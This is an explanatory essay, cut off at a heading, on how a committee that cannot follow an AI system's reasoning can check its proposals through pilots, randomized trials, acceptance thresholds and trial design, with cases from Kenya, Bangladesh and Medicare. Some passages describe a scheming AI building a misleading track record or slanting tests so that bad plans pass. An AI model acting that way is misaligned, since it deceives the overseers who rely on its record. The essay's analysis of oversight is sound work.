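# Turning hard-to-verify proposals into checkable ones

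## What a veto holder can and cannot check

In many institutions, one party designs a plan and another can refuse it. Ministries draft regulations that a legislature can accept or reject, and drug companies submit medicines that a regulator can approve or refuse. The *proposer* designs the plan and knows most about it, and may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The *veto holder* can accept or refuse the plan but does not write it. Veto holders have often known less about a plan than its proposer. Advanced AI systems widen this gap because they can produce plans faster than a committee can read them, using reasoning that no member can retrace.

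Five techniques let a veto holder rely on more than the proposer's word. A pilot tries the plan on a small part of the population, and a randomized trial is a pilot in which chance decides who gets the new treatment. A staged rollout extends the plan in increasingly large steps, and each step begins only if the previous one went well. Reversibility requirements make sure that the earlier state can be restored. A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. A registered prediction is a measurable forecast that the proposer records before the decision.

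In a hypothetical case, a government pays a disability benefit, and caseworkers decide each claim from medical reports and an interview. The average decision takes five months, and tribunals overturn many of the refusals that claimants appeal. An AI system proposes new rules that use several hundred weighted criteria to turn a claimant's medical and work records into a decision. It forecasts that the wait will fall to six weeks and that both wrong awards and wrong refusals will become rarer. A legislative committee can accept or refuse the rules but cannot amend them, and none of its members can follow the statistics behind the forecast.

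### Why some proposals are easier to check than others

The committee could easily check the system's proposal if it were the solution to an equation. Suppose the system claims that 1, 2 and 3 solve x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0. Finding those numbers takes some algebra, but checking them takes only arithmetic. Substituting 2 for x, for example, gives 8 − 24 + 22 − 6 = 0. Anyone who can multiply can do this, and the result doesn't depend on whether the system is honest. This is a *verification advantage*, which means that judging the proposal correctly takes much less knowledge and effort than producing it.

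The committee has nothing like that to work with when it judges the benefit rules, because much of what matters about them happens long after the vote. A claimant wrongly denied benefits in March may fall behind on the rent by autumn and end up in hospital the following year.

Other harm is spread too thinly to see in any one place. If the rules wrongly refuse one claim in 200, and there are a million claims a year, 5,000 people a year lose a benefit they should have had. Yet a committee member who reads 100 randomly chosen files has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no wrongful refusals, and might not recognise one if it turned up. Rarer faults are even harder to find: if a fault affects one claim in 10,000, someone has to read about 30,000 claims to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once.

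Members would still dispute some effects even if they could read every file. One member may think that a stricter medical test protects the fund for those who need it most, and another that it punishes people whose illness comes and goes. Counting outcomes would not settle that disagreement. The gradual loss of human influence over the programme, as experienced caseworkers leave and nobody replaces them, is also disputed, and it appears late and is spread out.

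### Is verifying easier than generating?

People who think about delegating work to AI disagree about how often checking work is easier than doing it. Optimists point to the many problems in computer science whose solutions a computer can check quickly, although nobody has found a quick way to produce them.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected with an example in which generating is trivial but verifying is, in general, impossible. Writing a computer program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, takes seconds. But a checker given an arbitrary program may have no way to find out whether it halts, because no general procedure answers that question for every program.

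Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment, replied that the checker need not settle the awkward cases. If whether a program halts depends on a deep open question, the checker can reject it and ask for one that obviously halts. Christiano compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the buyer can ask for a taller pile instead. The reply matters for veto holders because their only power is to send proposals back.

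Wentworth answered that refusing whatever looks doubtful does not stop an adversarial proposer, who will search for a bad program that *looks* obviously fine. Wentworth also thought everyday experience was a poor guide, because people mostly buy and outsource the kinds of work whose quality they can see.

Christiano accepted that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to watch the whole surface, but thought that a helper could offset this advantage. A security hole in software is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, even though finding one is very hard. A veto holder could therefore have other AI systems look for flaws, and would need to check only what they report. Another participant in the exchange objected that the veto holder wants to know whether any flaws are left, and that confirming and repairing reported flaws one after another never establishes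 that none are.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because much depends on what the proposer hands over with the proposal. For example, deciding whether 8,051 is the product of two primes takes some searching, but once someone supplies 83 × 97, anyone can quickly confirm it by multiplying the two numbers and checking that each is prime. Short evidence like this is often available for a claim that something exists, but usually not for a claim that something is absent everywhere, such as "no group of claimants will come off badly". The committee's worries are mostly about claims of absence.

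Christiano's list of fields where checking is easier fits this reading. It includes software, physics, graphics chips and quantum computers, provided the checker can use the software and has good tests for it, or can run experiments on the machine. In machine learning, Christiano noted, a checker typically needs more data than a paper contains, for example from an independent replication. So most of the advantage comes from being able to try the thing out. Christiano also extended the claim to philosophy and futurism, particularly where the work comes with a convincing justification. That part of the list is harder to accept, because a skilled and self-interested proposer can supply a convincing justification.

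Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating AI alignment research, is more pessimistic about such fields. He ranks domains by how well humans can evaluate work in them. What he calls "number-go-up" ranks highest, and the main question there is whether some clearly defined quantity improved. Normal science, including mathematics, comes next, and people there ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or makes new predictions they can test. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, ranks lowest. Evaluators there can't rely on experiments or formal proof and have to think the matter through, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement that way much weaker.

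Questions about the benefit rules span the whole ranking. Whether the average wait falls can be measured directly. Whether the rules make fewer mistakes than caseworkers is a question for normal science, which a comparison group and an agreed definition of "mistake" could answer. Whether the country will be better off in fifteen years for having decided disability by formula is a conceptual question. A proposer can be right about the waiting time without addressing the committee's main doubt, which may be about the long-term effect on the country.

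A veto holder who can't check a proposal might judge the proposer instead. Carlsmith separates evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and the veto holder could ask how the system's earlier proposals turned out. That helps only if the system behaves the same way on work that nobody can check as on work that somebody can. A scheming system, one that covertly seeks power for itself, could deliberately build a misleading record. Help from other AI systems may not be enough either. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how such help would let average online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

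### How well experts judge proposals by reading them

The dispute so far rests on examples, but one measurement comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic on whether people and AI models can pick the better of two research proposals before anyone has run the experiments. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* treated a judgement as reliable to the extent that researchers from outside the discussion shared it.

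On first reading, specialist researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Discussion alone did not raise the figure. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68 per cent, only where a researcher had discussed the proposals and also reported strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher saw a gap of at least two points. Even on these pairs, selected for having a clear winner, they estimate that researchers agree only 77 per cent of the time.

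AI models did worse, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice in 60 per cent of pairs. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. Some models shifted their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Baig and colleagues thought later models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

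These figures measure agreement with opinion. Nobody ran the 135 experiments, so nobody knows which proposals deserved to win. The researchers also worked fast. A reader in the public discussion of *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither the people nor the models had enough to form a considered view. A legislative committee can take months, but it lacks the training those ten researchers had. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from submissions to a leading conference, but it too labels each proposal sound or unsound by its reviewers' scores.

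The reasons for disagreement are more useful to a veto holder than the headline number. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes. About a third were reading problems: one researcher misread the text (17 per cent), both found it confusing (6 per cent), or one did not know the relevant earlier work (9 per cent). More time would fix much of that. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. Careful reading does little to settle those, but an experiment might. And 21 per cent arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which neither reading nor testing resolves.

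AI models look far more capable where experiments supply results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design experiments, see the outcomes and design more, while a separate fixed program did the coding. The score measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert on each task. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The two studies differ in subject, task and models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of feedback. But the contrast is what one would expect if judgement depends heavily on getting results back. It is also awkward for the committee, because AI systems may become excellent at producing plans with measurable results well before they, or anyone else, can reliably judge a plan by reading it.

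### Conversion

Reading the proposal settles little, so the veto holder needs something else to check. The proposer claims that if the government adopts these rules for everyone, things will go better from then on than under the old ones. *Conversion* replaces that claim with a test result, which the veto holder can check, and a *carry-over assumption*, which is whatever must be true for the result to bear on the full proposal.

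Suppose two regional offices use the new rules for a year. Independent doctors re-examine a sample of the decisions and find fewer mistakes than in offices that kept the old rules. The committee can check this result by having someone recount the mistakes. The assumption that the result will carry over to other offices and later years has several parts. Claimants elsewhere must resemble those in the two regions. Staff in other offices must apply the rules with the same care when nobody is studying them. Claimants and their advisers must not learn to fit their paperwork to the criteria, and the mistakes made in the tenth year must be similar to those made in the first.

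The committee is well placed to judge some of this. Its members know how their own districts differ from the two in the trial, and they need no statistics to suspect that lawyers will study a published formula. Conversion can therefore help a veto holder who cannot follow the proposer's reasoning, because it turns part of the question into one the veto holder knows enough to judge. The committee is still no better able to judge what will happen in the tenth year. A conversion is useful to the extent that the carry-over assumption is easier to judge than the claim it replaced. A proposer who picks the offices or defines "mistake" can also slant the test so that the result is true but the assumption is false.

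### Two errors and the acceptance threshold

A veto holder can err by letting a bad proposal through (a *false acceptance*) or by blocking a good one (a *false refusal*). False refusals are easy to overlook because no claimant learns that the blocked proposal would have got her the money in six weeks. A committee that refuses every proposal makes no false acceptances, but it also blocks every improvement.

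How sure the committee should be before accepting a proposal depends on the gain G from adopting a good one and the loss L from adopting a bad one, both measured relative to keeping the present rules.

| | The proposal is good | The proposal is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accepts | G | −L (false acceptance) |
| Committee refuses | 0 (false refusal) | 0 |

If p is the probability that the proposal is good, accepting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing is worth 0. Accepting is therefore better when p is above the *acceptance threshold*, p\* = L/(L + G). With G = 60 and L = 100, p\* is 100/160, or 0.625. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. Real proposals are seldom simply good or bad, and committee members will disagree about G and L, but the formula at least makes clear which quantities are in dispute.

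Suppose the committee has read the benefit rules, understood little, and puts the chance that they are good at one half. That is below 0.625, so it should refuse. Suppose it then gets a test that good proposals pass 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent. The probability that the rules are good becomes 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a failure, so the committee should accept if they pass and refuse if they fail. Over many such proposals, this policy gains an average of 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 14 per proposal. Refusing everything gains 0, accepting everything loses 20, and telling good from bad perfectly would gain 30. The imperfect test therefore achieves nearly half the gain of perfect judgement without requiring anyone on the committee to understand the criteria.

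Each of the five techniques is good to the extent that it lowers both false acceptances and false refusals for someone who cannot follow the proposer's reasoning. A committee can always reduce false acceptances alone by setting a stricter pass mark, if it is willing to turn away more good proposals. If a proposer slants the test so that bad proposals pass 80 per cent of the time, as good ones do, the probability that a proposal is good stays at one half after a pass. A committee that kept trusting such a test would lose 16 per proposal on average.

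The same calculation includes the carry-over assumption. Suppose the committee is 95 per cent sure that the result from the two offices is genuine, and thinks it 70 per cent likely that a genuine result would hold for the whole country. The chance that both are true is about 0.67, just over the threshold. If the committee thinks carry-over is only 60 per cent likely, the chance falls to 0.57. It should then refuse the rules unless it has some other reason to think them good, no matter how carefully the doctors counted.

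The probability that a passing proposal is good also depends on how many of the submitted proposals are good. An AI system can produce proposals easily, and if only one in ten is good, passing the 80/20 test raises that probability to just 0.31. The committee would need a far more discriminating test to accept any of the system's proposals.

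## Pilots and randomized trials

A well-run randomized trial separates good plans from bad ones far better than the 80/20 test, and it lets people who do not understand a plan find out whether it worked where it was tried. Proposers can slant a trial by choosing favourable sites and putting in extra effort, as officials did in Chinese policy pilots. Even a trial run in good faith does not show whether the plan will work as well in the rest of the country.

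### From the choice of outcome to the decision

The committee must first decide what the trial will measure. Waiting time is easy to measure because office records hold the dates. Wrong decisions need a definition, such as decisions that two independent doctors would reverse after re-examining the claimant without knowing which rules were used. The committee should also name one main outcome before any results come in. If analysts look at twenty unrelated outcomes and the new rules affect none of them, there is still about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement.

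Next, somebody draws lots to decide which claims follow the new rules and which follow the old ones. If offices volunteered instead, the volunteers would probably be the better-run ones, which make fewer mistakes under any rules. An analyst could try to correct for this by comparing them only with similar offices, but would have to know which similarities matter. The committee could not tell whether the analyst had picked the right ones.

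A lottery makes that knowledge unnecessary. The draw is unrelated to how ill a claimant is, how careful the caseworker is, or any other cause of error, including causes that nobody has thought of. With enough claims, the two groups will be nearly alike in everything except the rules, so if one group has clearly fewer mistakes, the rules are the reason. The committee can conclude this without knowing what any of the several hundred criteria does. It only needs to check that somebody really drew lots, that nobody moved claims between the groups afterwards, and that the doctors counted mistakes the same way in both.

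Luck alone will make the groups differ a little, so the trial needs enough claims for a real difference to stand out. A common rule is

n per group ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where n is the number of claims in each group, σ² is the variance of the outcome (how much it varies from claim to claim), and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. A trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of δ, which statisticians call its *power*. If there is no difference, it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding one, in one direction or the other.

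The 16 is 15.7 rounded up. The difference between two group averages has a standard error, or typical chance fluctuation, of √(2σ²/n). By convention, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 per cent of estimates to be significant, the true difference, δ, has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting δ = 2.8√(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ².

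Suppose caseworkers now get 10 per cent of decisions wrong, and the committee wants to know whether the new rules would reduce that to 8 per cent. A yes-or-no outcome with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0819 at the midpoint of 9 per cent. With δ = 0.02, the rule gives 16 × 0.0819/0.0004, or about 3,300 claims per group. Detecting smaller improvements takes far more claims, because the rule divides by δ². A fall from 10 to 9 per cent takes about 13,800 claims per group to detect, while a fall to 5 per cent takes fewer than 450.

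Say the doctors then find 330 mistakes in 3,300 decisions under the old rules and 264 in 3,300 under the new ones. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so it is statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. The committee should look at the whole range, because an improvement of 0.6 points might not repay the cost of retraining the staff.

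The trial is much more informative than the 80/20 test because useless proposals rarely pass it. Rules that achieve the 2-point fall pass 80 per cent of the time, while rules that change nothing show a significant improvement only 2.5 per cent of the time. If one proposal in ten is good, a pass raises the probability that a proposal is good from 0.1 to 0.78, which is above the committee's acceptance threshold of 0.625. But the result must also carry over to the whole country, and since 0.78 × 0.80 is about 0.625, the committee should accept only if it thinks a genuine result is at least 80 per cent likely to do so.

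A trial of this size also misses one in five proposals that would achieve the 2-point fall, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the rules don't help. Raising the power to 90 per cent would halve the number of missed proposals and take about 4,300 claims per group, which seems worthwhile if re-examining each claim costs little. No affordable trial would be large enough to reveal a fault that affects one claim in 10,000.

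### Effects that were never there

Programmes that do well in a pilot often do worse when governments expand them. *Will It Scale?* (2024), an essay by the economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List in *Issues in Science and Technology*, groups the causes into five categories: false positives, unrepresentative participants, unrepresentative conditions, harm to people outside the programme, and costs that rise as the programme grows.

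If a pilot's result is a false positive, the programme will not work at scale because it did not work in the pilot either. The American government expanded D.A.R.E., a programme meant to "inoculate" schoolchildren against the temptation of drugs, after a study in Honolulu found that it worked. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, the researchers put the chance of a false positive at 2 per cent, and later studies found that the programme did not work. Even at a 2 per cent risk, a country that tests hundreds of useless programmes and hears only about the successes will see several false positives.

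DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, measured how far this kind of selection can mislead. They studied nudges, which are small changes to a letter, form or reminder that leave people's options and financial incentives unchanged. Two American "nudge units", one working with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities, had kept records of every trial since 2015, whether or not it succeeded. DellaVigna and Linos compared the units' 126 randomized trials that had a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether somebody got vaccinated, with 26 trials from academic journals. The nudge-unit trials covered 23 million people, and the journal trials covered about 505,000.

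The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of this gap to selective publication. They estimate that researchers and journals were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial with no significant result, and that without this selection the journal average would have been about 3.9 points. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges themselves. For example, those in the journals more often involved contact in person.

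Small trials made the selection worse. The median group in the journal trials had 484 people, against 10,006 in the government ones. A journal trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, and an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant. If a nudge really adds 2 points, any significant estimate in its favour will be more than twice the true effect.

A veto holder who relied on the journals would have expected six times the benefit that governments got. This does not mean that any particular nudge lost five-sixths of its effect when used nationally, because the government units were not repeating the journals' trials. Asking the proposer for every trial of the idea, including the disappointing ones, would remove much of the veto holder's error. Asking experts would have helped less. Academic researchers whom DellaVigna and Linos surveyed typically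 expected 4.0 points from the government trials. People who worked on nudges in practice expected 1.95, much closer to the actual 1.4. Even that gain was a good return, because a better letter costs almost nothing extra to send.

### Other staff and other places

A real effect can also disappear because different people deliver the programme. In 2009 Kenya's government announced funding for schools to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts, outside the civil service and at lower pay. Trials in several countries had found that such teachers raised pupils' scores at low cost, and one likely reason was that they could lose their jobs if they taught badly. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether such teachers would still raise scores when the government employed them.

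Researchers sorted 192 government primary schools into matched groups of three, using records such as test scores and class sizes, and drew coloured balls from bags to assign the schools in each group at random. One school got a contract teacher under the charity World Vision, another got a teacher on the same terms under the Ministry of Education, and the third got no contract teacher. The trial ran from June 2010 to October 2011. Compared with schools that got no contract teacher, scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, while the effect in the ministry's schools was indistinguishable from zero.

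The ministry visited its schools less often and paid its teachers later. The national teachers' union also demanded permanent jobs and union wages for every teacher the government hired. The ministry's teachers could reasonably expect to keep a job however they performed, which would have removed the incentive that made the contracts work. Bold and colleagues are more tentative about these explanations than about the gap itself. The gap is also somewhat uncertain, because the ministry's schools happened to start with higher scores and the estimate for them depends on adjusting for that.

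For a veto holder, the trial's design matters as much as its result. The claim that a programme will work when the government runs it assumes that earlier results will carry over. Bold and colleagues tested this assumption directly by randomly assigning who ran the programme. Under political pressure, Kenya's government hired 18,000 contract teachers in October 2010, a year before the trial's final tests, and the national scheme left out the contract features that worked best in the trial.

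No Lean Season, a programme in northern Bangladesh, went wrong in a way that was harder to see. Farm work there becomes scarce before the main harvest, and many poor families go hungry. The programme lent households enough money for one person to travel elsewhere for work. Two randomized pilots, in 2008 and 2014, found large effects. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of households sending a migrant rose by 25 to 40 percentage points, from about 35 per cent. VoxDev's *The path to scale* gives a slightly smaller increase for the first trial, from 36 to 58 per cent, and reports that people in the households concerned ate 550 to 700 more calories a day.

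In 2017 and 2018 a local lender expanded the programme to more than 150,000 households a year, and researchers ran randomized trials again. The 2017 trial found no increase in migration, and the 2018 trial found an increase of at most 12 percentage points.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the loss to how the lender managed its staff. The loans helped only households that would send a migrant with a loan but not without one. The lender judged loan officers by how many loans they made, and the officers could not be sure which households these were, so the safest way to make a loan that led to a journey was to offer it to someone who already planned to go.

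In a hypothetical village of 100 households, 35 have someone who would travel anyway, 30 have someone who would travel only with a loan, and 35 have nobody who would travel even with one. If a loan officer lends to all 30 households that need a loan to travel and to 10 that would travel anyway, migration rises by 30 percentage points. If the officer instead lends to 12 that need a loan and 28 that don't, it rises by 12. The lender's records look the same in both cases, with 40 loans and 40 travelers, so only a comparison with villages that got no loans would reveal the difference.

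The evidence for this account is indirect. In 2018, only just over half of the households due to get an offer remembered one, and those that did were more often the kind that migrated anyway. From such figures, Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers made nearly twice as much effort to reach households that would have migrated without an offer as to reach others. Their draft is preliminary, but the mechanism could affect any programme that rewards staff for the number of people they enrol.

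The 12-point increase in the 2018 trial came entirely from the districts where the pilots had taken place. The loans had no effect in new districts next to them, although households there had similar incomes, schooling, family sizes and histories of migration. This should worry a committee relying on local knowledge, because a sensible person comparing the two areas would have expected the result to carry over.

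GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, withdrew its recommendation after the 2017 trial. Evidence Action, the charity behind the programme, closed it in 2019. *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* attributes the closure to the 2017 result and the end of the charity's relationship with its local partner after allegations of financial impropriety. It adds that migration subsidies may still work. Even so, the retest revealed a failure that two good pilots and the lender's own records had missed, which is what a veto holder would want from a retest.

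### Effects on everyone else

A programme can help the people in it at the expense of people outside it. That harm will hardly show up in a small pilot, and may even look like a benefit if it falls on the comparison group. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a test in which higher fares led Uber drivers to work longer hours. At scale, drivers spent some of the extra time taking passengers from one another.

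Researchers can look for such spillovers if they plan for it in advance. In Bangladesh, mass migration might have lowered wages or used up the jobs where migrants went. Mitchell and colleagues checked by leaving some villages without loans in areas where many others had them. Migration from the villages without loans rose slightly, so crowding out did not explain the programme's weak results.

Other effects appear only when nearly everybody gets the treatment. In a small experiment in Seattle, some Uber customers got a $5 coupon and took more rides, and the extra earnings covered the discount. When many more customers got the coupon, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell overall. Similarly, the plan for 18,000 contract teachers provoked the Kenyan union's campaign, but a few dozen teachers would not have.

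The benefit rules could easily have effects of this kind. No law firm will build a business around a formula that two offices use for a year, but several might if it were used to decide a million claims. Some costs also rise with scale. A pilot can hire the few doctors in a region who are good at re-examining claimants, while a national scheme may have to pay much more to attract enough of them, or hire less skilled ones.

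### Medicare's rule for expanding pilots

The United States has a standing rule for moving from pilot to certification to expansion. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation to test new ways of paying for and delivering health care, which it calls models. Most concern Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older people. The health secretary may expand a model nationwide if doing so is expected to cut spending without making care worse, or improve care without raising spending, and if nobody loses benefits. The chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare must also certify that the expansion will not increase spending. The actuary and the Innovation Center are in separate offices of that agency.

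According to GAO's *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the actuary's staff certify a model if they think it 90 to 95 per cent likely to reduce federal spending. They consider how the expanded version would differ from the tested one, so somebody other than the proposer judges whether the results will carry over. A threshold as strict as 90 per cent makes sense if a bad expansion loses nine times as much as a good one gains, and 95 per cent makes sense if it loses nineteen times as much.

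From 2011 to 2024 the center tested 70 models and expanded four. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023) reviewed the 49 models from the first decade with published evaluations and found statistically significant savings in six. The center spent $7.9 billion running its models, which reduced spending on care by $2.6 billion. The net cost, after rounding, was $5.4 billion, or 0.1 per cent of Medicare spending. The method CBO had used in 2010 would have predicted a net saving of $2.8 billion.

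One reason CBO gives for the disappointment is that nearly all the models were voluntary. Doctors and hospitals could join the ones they expected to profit from and leave if they lost money, which made savings for the government less likely. Another reason is that the models overlapped and gave the same providers conflicting incentives. The overlap also made evaluation harder, because some researchers reported that it was increasingly difficult to find a comparison group of providers who were in no other payment scheme.

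Certification did not guarantee savings after expansion. The actuary certified the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program in 2016 after its pilot showed small savings, but a later evaluation of the expanded version found no evidence of savings. There have been only four expansions, so one such case isn't enough to tell whether the actuary's probabilities are generally too high.

Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee (2026), called a 5 per cent success rate a failure, but that figure is too harsh because 24 of the 70 models were still under test in January 2025. More importantly, a good test produces a low pass rate when most proposals are bad. Only six of 49 models had shown clear savings, even with participants who had chosen to join, so many of the refusals to certify were probably right. Some may have been wrong, since two of the six were never certified and so strict a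 threshold is bound to block some good models.

In *Checking in on CMMI* (2024), the health department (HHS) defends the tests by arguing that all of them taught useful lessons, including those that missed the criteria. Some features were reused elsewhere. For example, one of the two uncertified models with savings supplied an advance-payment option for a permanent programme, according to the *2024 Report to Congress* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. But useful lessons are much harder to check than savings. If an agency can adopt parts of an uncertified model on that basis, the certification rule limits it less than the count of four suggests.

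### Making a pilot more like the full programme

Researchers and veto holders can reduce the loss at scale by designing the trial differently, though each design change addresses only some of the failures.

| Remedy | Failure it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large trials, with every result disclosed | Most false positives | Any difference between the trial and the full programme |
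| Choosing sites by lot from everywhere the plan will apply, with no opting out | Unrepresentative participants | Different staff, effects of full coverage |
| Ordinary staff, budgets and supervision | Most changes in delivery | Strain that appears only in a much larger organisation |
| Randomizing whole regions | Spillovers within a region, and local effects of treating everyone | National effects, such as a union's campaign |
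| A new randomized trial during expansion | Undetected losses that have appeared by then | Losses that come later or only at full coverage |

Running a pilot under ordinary delivery conditions is often the cheapest way to improve it. IPA, a research organisation that runs many such trials, recommends in *A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations* working out how the full programme would recruit its staff, listing everyone who would be acceptable, and drawing the pilot's staff from that list at random. In VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025), List similarly proposes testing a realistic version of a programme alongside the ideal one. For a preschool experiment in Chicago, he and his colleagues hired the kind of teachers who would normally apply to work in the district, because thousands of schools could not all have outstanding ones.

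Even a pilot run by ordinary staff can be too small to reveal problems that arise at a larger scale. Mani (2020), in *Experimental evidence, scaling and public policy*, argues that the burden of coordinating and handling information grows faster than the programme itself where the state is weak and its hierarchies are rigid. For example, headquarters may quickly answer questions from fifty offices about how to apply a criterion but be unable to keep up with a thousand.

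Randomizing whole offices or regions captures more of what happens when everybody in a place gets the treatment, but it takes far more data. Suppose offices' error rates differ for local reasons, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and doctors re-examine 100 claims in each office. Detecting the fall from 10 to 8 per cent then takes about 98 offices per group, or 9,800 claims per group instead of 3,300. Re-examining more claims in each office helps only up to a point, because the trial would still need about 66 offices per group even with unlimited claims. A pilot with the new rules in two offices and the old rules in two others could not detect the improvement, since chance differences between the offices would typically be twice as large. Matching offices on their past error rates before drawing lots, as Bold and colleagues did with schools, would reduce the number of offices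 needed. A country that randomizes by region and has only a dozen regions would still have too few for a precise answer.

IPA describes a design with two lotteries for cases where spillovers are a serious worry. The first decides which areas get the programme, and the second decides which eligible people within those areas get it. Comparing untreated people in the chosen areas with people in the other areas measures the spillover, and comparing those same untreated people with their treated neighbours measures the direct effect. This design costs more and needs a larger sample, so it makes sense mainly when spillovers could change the decision.

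A retest during expansion is the only remedy in the table that doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what will go wrong. In Bangladesh, researchers had planned for spillovers and new districts, but the trial also revealed a problem with loan officers' incentives. The committee could approve extending the benefit rules to half the regions, chosen by lot, while the other half kept their caseworkers for another year. It would have to be willing to stop if the improvement had disappeared. Once the last region switched, no office would be using the old rules, so the committee would have no comparison if mistakes later became more common.

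## Tests designed or run by the proposer

A committee that cannot understand a proposal will often let the proposer design the trial, because nobody else knows the plan well enough. Drug companies design and pay for trials of their own drugs, and ministries run their own pilots. A self-interested proposer can then get bad plans through without faking any results. It can choose a test that bad plans often pass, or submit so many bad plans that a few pass by luck. It can also pick favourable sites, or make things go unusually well while somebody is watching.

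### A truthful test that helps only the proposer

In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed that a test's results can be true and still leave the person who relies on them no better off. A proposer who wants every proposal accepted is in the same position as the prosecutor in their example, who wants to convict every defendant, while the judge wants to convict only those who are probably guilty. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that the prosecutor cannot falsify evidence but can choose which evidence to gather, for instance by deciding which forensic tests to order.

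Suppose 30 out of 100 proposals are good, and the veto holder accepts a proposal only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. Without a test, the veto holder refuses them all and is right 70 per cent of the time. With a perfect test, it would accept the 30 good ones. The proposer can double the number accepted by using a test that passes all 30 good proposals and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A proposal that passes is then 50 per cent likely to be good, so the veto holder accepts all 60 that pass.

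The veto holder now accepts 30 good proposals and 30 bad ones, and rightly refuses the other 40. It makes 70 correct decisions out of 100, the same as when it refused everything. The proposer therefore gets the whole benefit of testing, even though nobody has lied and the veto holder knows how the test works, sees the true result and draws the right conclusion from it.

If a share p of proposals is good and p is below the acceptance threshold p\*, the proposer can get a share p/p\* accepted. For the benefit committee, whose threshold is 0.625, that is 0.3/0.625, or 48 per cent. Of every 100 proposals, the committee would then accept 30 good ones, each worth 60 to it, and 18 bad ones, each a loss of 100, so the gains and losses cancel. If the committee had instead required the randomized trial from the last section, which 80 per cent of good proposals and 2.5 per cent of bad ones pass, it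 would have gained about 12.7 per proposal on average. A proposer could slant a trial of the benefit rules by running it on claims so simple that even mediocre rules usually decide them correctly.

A tougher standard helps if the proposer believes the committee will stick to it. Suppose the committee announces that it will accept only proposals at least 90 per cent likely to be good. The proposer's best test then passes the 30 good proposals and only about 3 bad ones, and the committee gains an average of 14.7 per proposal, close to the 18 it would gain with perfect judgement. But the committee would still do better to accept a proposal that is 80 per cent likely to be good, and a proposer who expects it to do so has no reason to design the stricter test. Medicare's rule partly solves this problem by leaving certification to the actuary, whose staff apply a strict threshold.

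The proposer's advantage depends on having a real result to show. If the proposer could only say whether a proposal was good, it would always say yes, and the veto holder would ignore it. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, for nearly all preferences the two sides might have, a sender (here, the proposer) gains from committing to a test exactly when its best test involves chance. The test in the example does, because chance decides which three in seven bad proposals pass.

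According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a proposer who tests in secret and shows only the results it likes can still get 60 per cent of proposals accepted, even if the veto holder is suspicious. This holds if the proposer can always run at least one test and the veto holder has a response to silence, such as refusal, that the proposer never prefers to the outcomes it was aiming for. Making proposers disclose every trial corrects for selective publication, as it would have in the nudge studies, but they can still design a trial that bad proposals often pass.

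### When a proposer facing a veto reveals anything

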